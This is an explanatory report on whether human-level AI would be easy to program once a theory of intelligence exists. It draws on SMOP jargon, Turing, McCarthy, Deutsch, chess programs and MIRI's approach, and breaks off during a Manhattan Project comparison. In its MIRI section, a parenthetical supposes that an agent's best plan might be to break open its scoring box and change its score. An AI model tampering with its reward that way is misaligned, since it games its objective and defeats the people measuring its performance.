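# Is building human-level AI a simple matter of programming once the theory is known?

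## What does "simple matter of programming" mean when it is said of AI?

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Authors define that level differently, and they disagree even more about what stands in the way of building such a machine. On one view, the obstacle is that nobody yet understands intelligence well enough to explain how a machine could have it, and once somebody does, the rest will be a simple matter of programming.

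Someone who believes this claim has reason to fund theorists before data centres, and to expect little from bigger versions of machines whose makers lack the theory. They should also expect human-level AI to arrive soon after the theory is discovered, since the remaining work would be easy. The mathematician Alan Turing expected the programming to be the main work, while the physicist David Deutsch thinks the main difficulty is the missing theory.

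### An old joke among programmers

Programmers shorten "simple matter of programming" to SMOP, and some say "small" instead of "simple". The best-known definition is in the Jargon File, a glossary of slang that Raphael Finkel started at Stanford in 1975 and other hackers (in the old sense of people who program for the love of it) have maintained since. The 1983 version defines a SMOP as a piece of code, not yet written, "whose anticipated length is significantly greater than its intellectual complexity". Its example is a remark that it's easy to change a FORTRAN compiler to compile COBOL as well. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run. FORTRAN was a language for scientific calculation and COBOL one for business records, so anyone who had built a FORTRAN compiler knew roughly how to build one for COBOL, but also knew that little of the old code could be reused.

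A programmer can use "simple matter of programming" (SMOP) sincerely, for a program that could obviously be written but isn't worth the trouble. More often the phrase is ironic, meaning that a program would solve the problem but would take a very long time to write. A later version of the Jargon File's *SMOP* entry adds a second sense for ironic use by the "intended victim", the programmer who hears a suggestion that seems easy to the person making it and can already see how much work it involves.

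The tenth edition of IBM's dictionary of company slang, from 1990, defines SMOP slightly differently, as something quite possible that would need resources nobody has. According to the entry, the implication is that "given a few person-centuries, all things are possible". In both definitions the method is known, but the glossaries give different reasons why the program never gets written. For the hackers it isn't worth the effort, and for IBM's staff nobody has the resources.

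The joke is older than either entry. The April Fools' issue of the trade magazine Datamation (1971) carried an article called "Big System Games", in which Ethan Shedley described the habits of people on large computer projects as games, after the psychiatrist Eric Berne's bestseller *Games People Play*. In one of them, SMOP, a player proposes a design change that looks simple, and unexpected consequences and delays follow. Years later, slang glossaries still omitted the term. *AIWORD.RF* (Steele, Finkel and Woods, 1977), compiled from the MIT and Stanford AI laboratories, has no entry for SMOP, and neither does the 1981 edition of IBM's dictionary. It would be rash to credit anyone with coining the term. The Jargon File (2003) warns that word origins are probably the least reliable information in it, because hackers keep inventing the same usages independently.

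Some people use the phrase sincerely. In January 1991 John Dybowski, writing in the hardware magazine *Circuit Cellar INK*, called the software side of a device he had built "just a simple matter of software". Wiktionary's *SMOP* entry includes an example from a 2003 book on the programming language Perl, whose author says that the code for the remaining step is a SMOP now that readers know how to deal with events. Managers and hardware engineers are reputed to talk this way more than programmers do, though nobody seems to have measured this. They have a reason to, since changing a program does look easy compared with designing a new circuit or getting a whole industry to change a standard.

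The claim about AI has the same form as the sentence in the Perl book: now that we know how, the code is a SMOP. Its supporters mean it sincerely, but a listener who knows the slang will also hear the ironic meaning, which is a fair warning that routine work can be enormous. The 1983 definition compares the code's length with its intellectual complexity and puts no limit on the length. Even if no new ideas are needed after the theory, supporters could still be wrong by decades about when the machine will be ready.

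Hackers also use a term that means nearly the opposite of SMOP. They call a problem "AI-complete" if nobody can solve it without first solving human-level AI. The name imitates "NP-complete", which in the theory of computation describes a family of problems so closely linked that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all. Calling a job a SMOP implies that programmers already know the method and only have to do the work, while calling it AI-complete implies that they don't know the method. The AI-complete label is a conjecture, and anyone who gets a machine to do the task by some narrower route has refuted it. Human-level AI is the standard example of something nobody knows how to program, so calling it a simple matter of programming would be a contradiction without the condition that the theory is known. The claim is that the theory would supply the missing method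 and leave only routine work. Whether any theory could do that depends on what the word "theory" covers.

### Three things called "the theory"

Hackers used the word "theory" loosely. In the 1977 glossary, Steele and colleagues defined THEORY as an "idea, plan, story, or set of rules", and one of their examples is "What's the theory on dinner tonight?", with the answer "Chinatown, I guess." In that sense, any project with a plan has a theory. Researchers who say that AI lacks a theory mean something more substantial, but they use the word for at least three different kinds of knowledge.

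Suppose a family wants a computer program to work out how to load sixty items, from a sofa to a box of lamps, into one moving van.

They might know that the job can be done, because everything they own arrived five years ago in a van of the same size and they have bought nothing since. This is a possibility result, an argument that a task can be done in principle, with no account of how. The argument is good, but it doesn't help them load the van. The matching argument about AI is that human brains do intellectual work, brains are physical objects, and a computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process as closely as one likes, so a computer can do intellectual work. Philosophers have disputed these steps, but even if they are all correct, they show only that a computer can do this work in principle.

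Or the family might write down exactly what a good load is. Every item is inside the van, no two items occupy the same space, nothing heavy rests on anything fragile, and neither axle carries more than its limit. This is a specification, an exact statement of what the machine should compute, whether or not anyone can compute it in practice. A competent programmer could quickly turn it into a short, correct program that tries every arrangement, tests each against the list, and stops at the first that passes. But sixty items can be loaded in about 8 × 10^81 different orders, before counting the ways to turn each item. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need more than 10^65 years to try them all.

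Experienced movers load the largest and heaviest things first, against the front wall. They build upwards in tiers, push soft bags into the gaps, and accept a load that fits without looking for the best one. They can also explain that this works because a few big objects cause most of the trouble, and once those are in place the small ones can go almost anywhere. This is a design theory, an account of a mechanism that would do the task with the time, memory and data available. A program built on it would not be guaranteed to find a way to fit everything in whenever one exists, but it would finish within minutes.

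If "the theory" is a possibility result, it is false that the programming is simple once the theory is known, because knowing that something can be done leaves all of the work to do. Cowlishaw's *IBM Jargon and General Computing Dictionary* (1981), compiled from his colleagues' contributions, includes a joke about treating what is possible as easy. He first defined "trivial" as "possible", and added that people normally use the word when no one in the room, including the speaker, can think of a solution.

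If "the theory" is a specification, the claim is true but unhelpful, because the programming is simple but the program is useless. The specification may also be hard to write. Cowlishaw has an entry for the DWIM ("Do What I Mean") instruction, a mythical command for the frustrated programmer who could not define what he wanted but would recognise it if he saw it. Most people are in that position with intelligence. They can tell a clever answer from a stupid one, at least in subjects they know, but could not write down the test they are applying.

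The claim is interesting only if the theory is a design theory, and even then it depends on how much detail the theory contains. "Big things first" leaves the programmer many decisions, such as what to do with a piano stool that fits under the table or a lamp whose shade comes off. Each answer makes the theory longer and the remaining work easier, until the theory is more or less the program written out in English. A design theory that settled every question would make the programming simple, but only because the work would already have been done in writing the theory. So the claim needs a theory that is compact enough to count as an insight and detailed enough that the remaining decisions are routine.

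### Two ways for a project to be stuck

A project is theory-limited when it lacks an idea it needs, so that spending more labour or money on known methods would not finish it. The family's program is theory-limited as long as they have only the specification. Renting a thousand computers instead of one would only reduce the waiting time from a number with sixty-six digits to one with sixty-three.

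A project is engineering-limited when people know the principles but lack labour, money, materials, data or computing power. The COBOL compiler is a clear example. The loading program becomes engineering-limited once somebody explains the movers' rules to the programmer, since all that remains is to write the code and take the measurements. An engineering-limited project may still be far from done, or may never be finished. IBM's definition of a SMOP describes an engineering-limited project that is hopeless because the resources it needs are unavailable. A project can also be engineering-limited in one part while another part still needs a new idea.

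"Engineering" here has to mean much more than writing code. Cowlishaw's dictionary defines a "toy" project as one in which coding is a significant part of the effort, and adds that in a real project it is a negligible part of the costs. That was a joke about IBM in 1981, but it fits machine learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, rather well. Programmers write a fairly short program containing a very large number of adjustable values, and then train it. During training, a computer shifts the values little by little until the outputs score better on many examples or practice tasks. The system's abilities come from this process rather than from instructions written line by line. People also have to collect the examples, build and power the computers, keep the training run going when something fails, and test the result to find out what it can do, because they can't learn that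 from reading the code.

The old definition of a SMOP doesn't quite fit this kind of work because it measures a job by the length of the code, and a system with short code can still cost a great deal in chips, electricity and data. If "programming" in the claim about AI meant only typing the code, the claim would be close to true simply because typing is a small share of any large project, with or without a theory. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means that all of the engineering is the easy part.

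### Three premises

Taken this way, the claim rests on three separate premises: that there is a theory of intelligence short enough for people to find, that the rest of the work is routine once they have it, and that nobody can build the machine without the theory.

Each of them could be false while the other two are true, as the example of loading a moving van shows. Perhaps good loading has no principle behind it, and a mover's skill consists of several thousand scraps of knowledge about sofas, mirrors and potted plants. Then there is no short theory to find. Or perhaps the principle is as simple as "big things first", but using it means weighing and measuring every object in the house and judging how much each can bear, which takes the family longer than loading the van by hand. Then the theory exists, but the work after it isn't easy. Or perhaps a company trains a program on records of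 a hundred thousand loads until it packs as well as the company's best crew. There may still be a principle, but the program works before anyone has stated it.

It may be possible to specify intelligent behaviour in a few lines, so someone could reasonably conclude that a short theory of it exists. Someone who has worked from a good blueprint could also reasonably believe that a detailed design theory can make the remaining work routine. Together, these beliefs show that a short theory would make human-level AI easy to build only if the short theory and the detailed one are the same. In the van example, they were different. A few lines defined a good load, but a program based on that definition alone would have needed 10^65 years of computing. The knowledge that made the program practical was discovered separately, by people who had loaded a lot of vans.

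Even if a short theory exists and building from it would be routine, it follows only that finding the theory is one way to get human-level AI. The conclusion that engineers are wasting their time until the theorists have finished also depends on the premise about order, namely that people can't build human-level AI without first understanding it.

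## Who expected the programming to be the main work, and who the easy part?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether a computer could ever pass for a person in a typed conversation. Few working computers existed at the time. In his imitation game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Passing is a narrower achievement than doing the full range of intellectual work, but Turing thought the questions could cover almost any subject, and he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

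Turing called the problem "mainly one of programming" because he expected engineers to supply the hardware. He wasn't worried about the speed of machines, since parts of existing ones already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but they would need more memory. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end, guessed that most of it was used for visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 (about 125 megabytes), half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. The computer at Manchester stored about 165,000 binary digits, some 6,000 times fewer than 10^9, but he considered 10^7 practicable with the techniques of the day.

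Then somebody had to fill the memory. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and he thought that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

The estimate is correct only if the workers never take a day off. At 250 working days a year, they would have produced three quarters of a billion digits after fifty years. Either way, the project would have needed thirty of the person-centuries in IBM's joke.

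He added a condition, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Every digit would have to be right the first time and belong in the finished program. The estimate also depends on the programmers already knowing what to write, and Turing was aware that they didn't. Earlier in the paper he explained that programming a machine to do what a person does means asking the person how it is done and translating the answer into instructions. This works for long division, but people can't say how they hold a conversation. Turing agreed with critics that nobody could write rules for what a person should do in every situation, and gave the example of a traffic light that shows red and green together.

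Turing thought that human behaviour might still follow laws, such as squeaking when pinched, but he doubted that anyone could count on finding them by observation. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. A short program can therefore be very hard to work out from what it does, so even a short theory of intelligence might not be easy to find.

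Turing used "programming" for something much larger than a simple matter of programming. He described the task as to "find out how to programme these machines to play the game", so the work included discovering how to do it.

### Teaching a child machine

Turing thought fifty years of programming without mistakes was too slow, and wanted "some more expeditious method". He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience, so programmers could write a child's mind and teach it instead of writing an adult's. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism was small enough to program easily. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

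This avoids programming most of the billion digits by hand, but some work would have to be thrown away, because Turing didn't expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare them. He likened this to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. He expected people to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. The experimenter would therefore learn some of the theory while building the machines, by studying the ones that work poorly.

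Turing also saw that teaching could be slow. A machine can learn from rewards and punishments if its makers build it so that a reward makes the preceding behaviour more likely and a punishment makes it less likely. But a pupil with no other source of information learns at most one binary digit from each reward or punishment, so passing on a billion digits would take about a billion of them. Turing pointed out that a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He therefore suggested also giving the machine instructions in a symbolic language. He had taught one child machine a few things himself, but he considered his method too unorthodox to count as a real success.

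Turing wrote that a teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, but he didn't treat this as a reason to give up. He had already allowed machines into the imitation game that were built largely by experiment, so that their builders couldn't satisfactorily describe how they worked. He therefore rejected the premise that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. He did need something like the premise that there is a short theory to find, but only for the child's mechanism, and he offered that as a hope.

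### The Dartmouth proposal

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for ten people and two months to study the subject. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to imitate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

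The topics that McCarthy and colleagues planned to study suggest that they were short of ideas rather than programmers. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated this precisely or worked out examples. Research on how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts had produced partial results and needed "more theoretical work". They also wanted a theory of how large a calculation has to be. They noted that a machine that can check whether an answer is right can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order, but that this is inefficient.

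The study rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The proposal supports the premise that building is routine once the theory is known, but only if the theory is already nearly a program. It gives no reason to think that such a theory would be short. McCarthy and colleagues expected a significant advance on one or more of the topics in two months, but they did not promise to find the theory in that time.

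### McCarthy's five to five hundred years

By the end of 1972, John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, thought that human-level AI needed at least one major stroke of genius and possibly more. He thought the rest might then take only a few years, or many discoveries might have to come one after another. Because researchers hadn't identified all the main problems, he would say only that the job would take between five and five hundred years.

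The first of those possibilities is close to the claim that programming is simple once the theory is known, but McCarthy qualified it with "perhaps". His memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) explains why he wouldn't promise more. He was sure that machines would eventually do any intellectual task people can do, because he took intelligence to be a mechanism and thought that people could understand any mechanism and put it on a computer. He wrote that the evidence for this had hardly changed in twenty years. It showed that such machines were possible, but it didn't help a funding agency decide what to pay for.

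In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme with a good chance of producing it by a given date. He compared the difficulty to that of using DNA to design an artificial animal that has specified properties and breeds true. He found progress in the theory disappointingly slow, though no worse than in genetics before the discovery of DNA's structure, and he blamed mistaken ideas about method. He thought researchers should first work out what a machine needs to know about the world and how to represent it, and only later how to use that knowledge efficiently.

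McCarthy also asked whether a goal was "within development range", meaning that a planned programme could be expected to reach it. In 1973 he judged that human-level vision was out of range, but that vision good enough for factories, cars and military equipment was probably within it. This is much like this report's division of projects into theory-limited and engineering-limited ones. In *Artificial Intelligence*, written for an encyclopedia, McCarthy (1978) divided the whole field this way. The scientific part was discovering which intellectual mechanisms a problem requires, and the engineering part was writing the programs or building the machines.

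In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres attributes to him a joke from the same year that success would take 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. The joke puts the physicists first, but it also allows for a lot of engineering, since three tenths of the funding for the wartime atomic bomb project would have been an enormous budget for writing programs.

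In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) repeated his 1972 estimate for human-level AI, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He said more of the same would not be enough, whether that meant computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written statements of common sense, or bigger neural nets (programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells). He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and that his own were probably insufficient.

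In the same slides, McCarthy conceded that human-level AI could come before a theory of intelligence. He worked on the logical approach, in which people write down facts about the world and rules for reasoning with them. If that approach succeeded, he argued, people would have learned how to represent the information a machine needs to achieve its goals. But "a learning or evolutionary system might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding". This is compatible with his call for new ideas, because a new way to train a machine is also a new idea, and somebody could have it without knowing how intelligence works.

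### Deutsch's missing philosophy

Of the four positions, David Deutsch's most plainly makes the programming the easy part. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, says AI research has made no progress towards general intelligence because nobody understands how creativity works. *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) quotes his next sentence: "Once that has been solved, programming it will not be difficult."

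The title of that web page comes from a test that Deutsch proposes in the same book. If someone claims to have explained a mental ability but can't program it, they haven't understood it. The test is sensible, but it makes his prediction about programming hard to refute. If a philosopher published an account of creativity and programmers struggled with it for thirty years, Deutsch could reply that the account was incomplete, since under his test a theory counts only if it is detailed enough to program from. The test also requires only that people who understand an ability can program it, however long that takes.

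Why couldn't programmers skip the philosophy and keep improving a machine until it behaves intelligently? Deutsch has two connected answers.

Deutsch's 2012 essay on the subject begins with a program that converts temperatures. A customer can specify it exactly by saying which output should follow each input. A customer who wanted a program to come up with new explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, could not do the same, because listing the acceptable explanations would mean making the discovery before writing the program. In a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch concludes that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality". He means that there is no fixed criterion for a successful output, so programmers will have to give up their usual technique of choosing a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

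Turing's imitation game needs an interrogator who can think, so nobody can automate it without already having an AGI. Human judges could do the testing instead, perhaps over the internet, while a program improves through conversation with them. Deutsch objects that this assumes that the longer a program keeps the judge unsure, the closer it is to being a person, and he sees no reason to expect that. He agrees with Turing that people would recognise an AGI if they met one, but denies that this would help anyone build one.

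Deutsch's real disagreement with Turing is about whether gradual improvement leads to human-level AI. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies a teacher, and he expected the experimenter to learn something from each mediocre child machine. That method works if a machine that does slightly better is usually also slightly closer to the goal. Deutsch thinks such improvements lead to something other than an AGI. He observes that chess programs got better because programmers restricted them ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate, whereas an AGI could refuse to play or invent a different game. His account fits chess programs well, but it is less convincing when he extends it to every advance in AI, because language models have gained a wider range of abilities from training on text about nearly everything.

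In an online forum discussion of Deutsch's 2012 essay, one reader pointed out that a computer can check a proposed explanation of dark matter against existing measurements, whereas a conversation needs a human judge. A program could generate hypotheses at random, work out their consequences and discard the ones that don't fit. This would be hopelessly slow, but the reader considered speeding it up an engineering problem and concluded that creativity is just search. Another reader replied that this was like saying dark matter is just physics, which is true but doesn't help anyone who needs a method that finishes. Deutsch also calls the quest for understanding a search, but through a space of ideas too large to exhaust and with an objective that the searcher keeps changing. The first reader's objection does weaken his claim that nobody can state a test in advance, at least for scientific theories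 with data to fit, but it doesn't supply a design theory.

They also argued about learning from experience. Deutsch had written that after seeing thousands of calendars with years beginning "19", he was not surprised when one began "20", so he can't have been extrapolating from what he had seen. His critics answered that he had seen much more than calendars and had learned how counting works, which a program given enough varied data could learn too. A defender of Deutsch said that the amount of data wasn't the problem, because checking the calendar every second instead of every day would produce far more data but no warning that the digits were about to change. Both points are reasonable, but the critics meant a wider range of data, and the defender's example only adds more of the same kind.

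One reader noticed that evolution is a harder case for Deutsch, because it produced human intelligence without a philosophical account of creativity and without aiming at anything like the imitation game. Deutsch considers whether people could repeat this by evolving AGIs from apelike programs in a virtual world. He says that if the experiment succeeded, it would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering. That may be an excellent reason not to try, but it doesn't show that the experiment would fail, as it must if theory has to come before the machine.

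Deutsch bases his premise that a short theory exists on biology. People can create explanations and other apes can't, he argues, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A reader had a good reply. Suppose intelligence takes four ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them. The difference between the species is then small, but a programmer who knew only the fourth ingredient would still have to supply the other three, and nobody had built a machine with all the abilities of a chimpanzee. Deutsch's argument may show only that the step from chimpanzee to human was short.

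The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports Deutsch's later response to a test suggested by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Suppose a future OpenAI language model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. If OpenAI's engineers built such a model by training bigger models, without a theory of creativity, he would have to give up his premise that the theory must come before the program.

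### A theorem or a colony on Mars

In another online discussion, a contributor tried to work out why people who agreed about so much else disagreed about when AGI would arrive. The contributor thought some of them saw it as an unsolved problem in mathematics, so that a few people in a basement might have the crucial insight and build the machine soon afterwards. The contributor compared it instead to colonizing Mars, or possibly Pluto, and expected an AGI to be a collection of thousands or millions of specialised programs, with code probably too big for a few people to hold in their heads.

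In this discussion, the people who thought that AGI needs a deep insight gave the earlier dates, because an insight can come at any time. The contributor suspected that there was no short theory to find and that AGI differed from existing AI mainly in quantity, and expected to wait a century or two.

Someone replied that the comparison with Mars was too generous. A person who wants to colonize Mars can list what is needed, starting with rockets, fuel and life support, and give each item to a different team. Nobody knew how to write such a list for AI, as McCarthy had told his funders in 1973. A third participant suggested that AI might still turn out like Mars if somebody worked out how to divide up the problem. Theory would then limit progress toward AGI until the list existed, and engineering would limit it afterwards, possibly for a long time.

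Another participant asked the contributor whether a thousand cooperating species, each with a different ability, would equal a human being. The archerfish can shoot down insects with water and the chameleon can move its eyes independently, but it is hard to see how such abilities add up to reading. The contributor answered that the species could equal a human if a powerful enough process had shaped how they worked together. That process might be clever design or many rounds of trial and error with simpler machines, much as Turing had proposed for his child machine.

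## How can one tell whether a project is waiting for theory or for engineering?

In 1950 Turing estimated the labour needed to program a conversational machine, and in 1973 McCarthy told his funders that nobody could draw up a plan for human-level AI. Both knew computers as well as anyone alive, so even an expert cannot dependably tell you whether a project lacks an idea or only money. Four questions can help an outsider check.

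Four questions can help show whether a project is waiting for theory or for engineering. Could someone write the program if computing power were unlimited? Can anyone estimate what the work will cost, and does more money bring completion closer? Can competent outsiders reproduce the result from published work? When something fails, do the builders find a faulty part or an unknown phenomenon? People have asked each of these about one project or another, but this report is responsible for grouping them as four tests. Chess programs and the atomic bomb are good cases because both projects were finished, so we can check the answers. Fusion power is unfinished and shows how hard the tests are to apply while a project is under way.

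### Chess on a free computer

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about a touring automaton that appeared to play chess. He concluded correctly that a person was hiding inside it, but some of his reasons were bad. One, which *Unbounded analysis* (an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital) quotes at length, was that no machine could play chess even in principle. He argued that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows from the one before, but that in chess no move has to follow from any other. Poe was missing an idea, and more brass and better clockmakers wouldn't have helped, because he couldn't have told the clockmakers what to build.

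Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described what Poe lacked, a way for a machine to choose a move by working backwards from the positions it could lead to. The method is usually called minimax. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, illustrated it with a position in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Each of the nine resulting positions gets a score, with higher scores for positions that are better for White. The scores in the last column below are his, and the rest are invented to fill in the example.

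| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | After the second | After the third | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +5 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +9 | +2 | −7 |
| C | −6 | 0 | +8 | −6 |

Move B could lead to the best position on the board, but only if Black blunders. A sensible Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so White should assume the worst in each row and choose the row where the worst is least bad, which is A. In symbols, White's choice is the move that achieves

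max over White's moves ( min over Black's replies ( score ) )

and a program can look further ahead by alternating more maximums and minimums.

To play perfectly, the program would follow every line to the end of the game, where each position is a win, a draw or a loss and its value doesn't have to be estimated. The rules limit how long a game can go on without a capture or a pawn move, so the tree of possible moves is finite. Shannon imagined two players with unlimited intellect looking at the board for a moment, after which one resigns or they agree to a draw.

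The program for perfect play is short, and it is hopeless. Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 moves by each side gives

(10^3)^40 = 10^120

variations. He wrote that a machine checking one every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. The arithmetic actually gives about 10^106 years, though nobody would have noticed the difference. Perfect chess therefore passes the unlimited-computation test, and what Shannon had was a specification. He knew this, and spent most of the paper on something more modest.

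Shannon's practical program stops after a few moves and scores the position by a rough formula. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then adjusts for weak pawns and freedom of movement. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes even at a "very optimistic" microsecond each. The program would also play badly, because it might score a position just after capturing a queen, when the opponent is about to take one back. He proposed following captures and checks until the position is quiet, and ignoring moves that look pointless. He thought a program with both improvements would play fairly strong chess at about human speed.

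IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, in May 1997. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe how they built it, and we can use their figures to roughly separate the contributions of hardware, labour and new ideas.

Deep Blue used 480 specially designed chess chips. In the longer searches of its 1997 match, it examined 126 million positions a second on average, or about 23 billion in three minutes. A computer running at Shannon's optimistic speed of a million positions a second would have needed more than six hours to examine that many for a single move.

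The work on Deep Blue included three years of designing its first chess chip, which arrived with faults and had to be revised. IBM had hoped to have a machine with 1,000 chips by 1992, but that was too much work for a team of three. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team decided that the machine's search was good enough and spent most of the next fifteen months on the scoring formula. They designed a new chip that recognised over 8,000 features of a position, some added because of particular mistakes in the lost match, and set most of the weights by hand. Grandmasters, mainly Joel Benjamin, compiled about 4,000 opening positions.

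The contribution of ideas is harder to measure. One of the most important was alpha-beta pruning, which several people, McCarthy among them, thought of independently. The table above illustrates it. Once the program has worked out that move A guarantees +1, it looks at Black's first reply to move B and finds −7. It can then drop B, since Black's other two replies can't make B better than A. The same happens with C, so the program scores five positions instead of nine and still chooses the same move. The saving grows quickly with depth. With 30 moves in each position and three moves by each side, the full tree has 729 million final positions, while alpha-beta needs about 54,000 if it examines the best moves first.

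In three minutes Deep Blue looked at every line to an average depth of 12.2 half-moves, and followed some lines much further. Without pruning or other shortcuts, a tree of that depth has around 10^18 final positions, which Deep Blue's chips would have taken about 260 years to score. Neither the chips nor the search methods would have been enough alone. Campbell and colleagues also say that no single factor explains the win.

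Better algorithms might have made up for the missing hardware. An online essay from 2020, *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimates that Stockfish 8, a later chess program, would play at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. The estimate comes from limiting how many positions the program could examine on a modern machine and converting that limit into the speed of older ones, so it doesn't demonstrate what a 1994 computer could have done. It implies that better algorithms were equivalent to at most a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. But Stockfish's developers found many of its improvements by playing huge numbers of test games on later computers, so programmers in 1994 had no practical way to discover the program, even if their computers could have run it well enough.

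Chess isn't unusual in this. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that in six areas, including chess, gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from better hardware, and had mostly come in small steps. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* gives the same estimate with low confidence. The data are noisy, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that once one great idea arrives, only routine programming remains.

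### A computer the size of Jupiter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the unlimited-computation test to decide what to work on. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), its researcher Nate Soares divided the open problems of AI into those that people know how to solve in principle but not in practice, and those that they couldn't solve even by brute force. MIRI chose to work on the second kind. Soares argued that anyone who can't say how they would write a program for a computer the size of Jupiter is probably missing some important concepts, and isn't ready to write a practical version.

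Soares's example is a machine with the simplest goal he could think of, to make as much diamond as possible. It has to build a model of the world from sensor data, predict what would happen under different plans, and check how much diamond each prediction contains. Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern, so the program must be able to find the carbon atoms in its own model, and still find them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares said that nobody knew how to write such a program, even one that could run as slowly as it needed to.

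*Unbounded analysis* illustrates how the test can expose a theory that only looks complete. In its example, a philosopher explains that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and uses a Greek letter for it. A programmer writes the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, using random numbers for the goodness. When the programmer tries to replace those numbers with a real calculation, it becomes clear that the theory doesn't include one. Someone who had first asked how to write the program with unlimited computing power would have found this gap on a whiteboard, before writing any code.

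Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. A pass shows only that someone has a specification. Chess passed in 1950, but decades of work on new ideas and chips, with help from grandmasters, were still to come. *Unbounded analysis* adds that mistakes in a program that needs unbounded computing power are likely to survive because nobody can run it, and that it's easy to simplify away the part of the problem that was confusing.

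The answer also depends on what one assumes is supplied with the computer. Soares thought that brute force could solve the problem of holding a conversation, given an indestructible box that asks questions and scores the answers. The program could try every possible explanation of how the box works, as in Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, and give whatever answers the surviving explanations predict will score well. (The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan may be to break it open and change the score.) But assuming a box that can tell good answers from bad ones on any subject is assuming a lot. Deutsch similarly complained that judging Turing's game takes a person. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about whether a problem passes, depending on whether they think it is fair to assume such a box.

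### What two billion dollars could buy

For projects that don't reduce to a program, it is more useful to ask whether anyone can plan the work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a project that had its theory and needed only money. That is roughly true of the uranium bomb, but the plutonium bomb ran into problems that money alone couldn't fix.

By 1942 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, that the split released more neutrons, and that enough of the right material in one place would explode. They thought the hard part would be producing the material. According to The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy.

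In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, sent President Roosevelt a report that itemised about half a billion dollars of work. Planners could therefore estimate the project's cost, although it eventually came to about two billion, four times as much. Most of the money went on factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos. Extra money saved time because it let the planners build several kinds of uranium plant at once, as well as reactors for plutonium, without waiting to learn which production method was best. In the end they fed the partly enriched uranium from one plant into the next.

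Los Alamos planned to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of material at another, so that together they are large enough to explode. The pieces have to meet before a stray neutron starts the reaction, or the bomb will blow itself apart with very little effect. Until 1944 the laboratory had only tiny samples of plutonium made in particle accelerators, and these samples emitted few enough neutrons for a fast gun to work.

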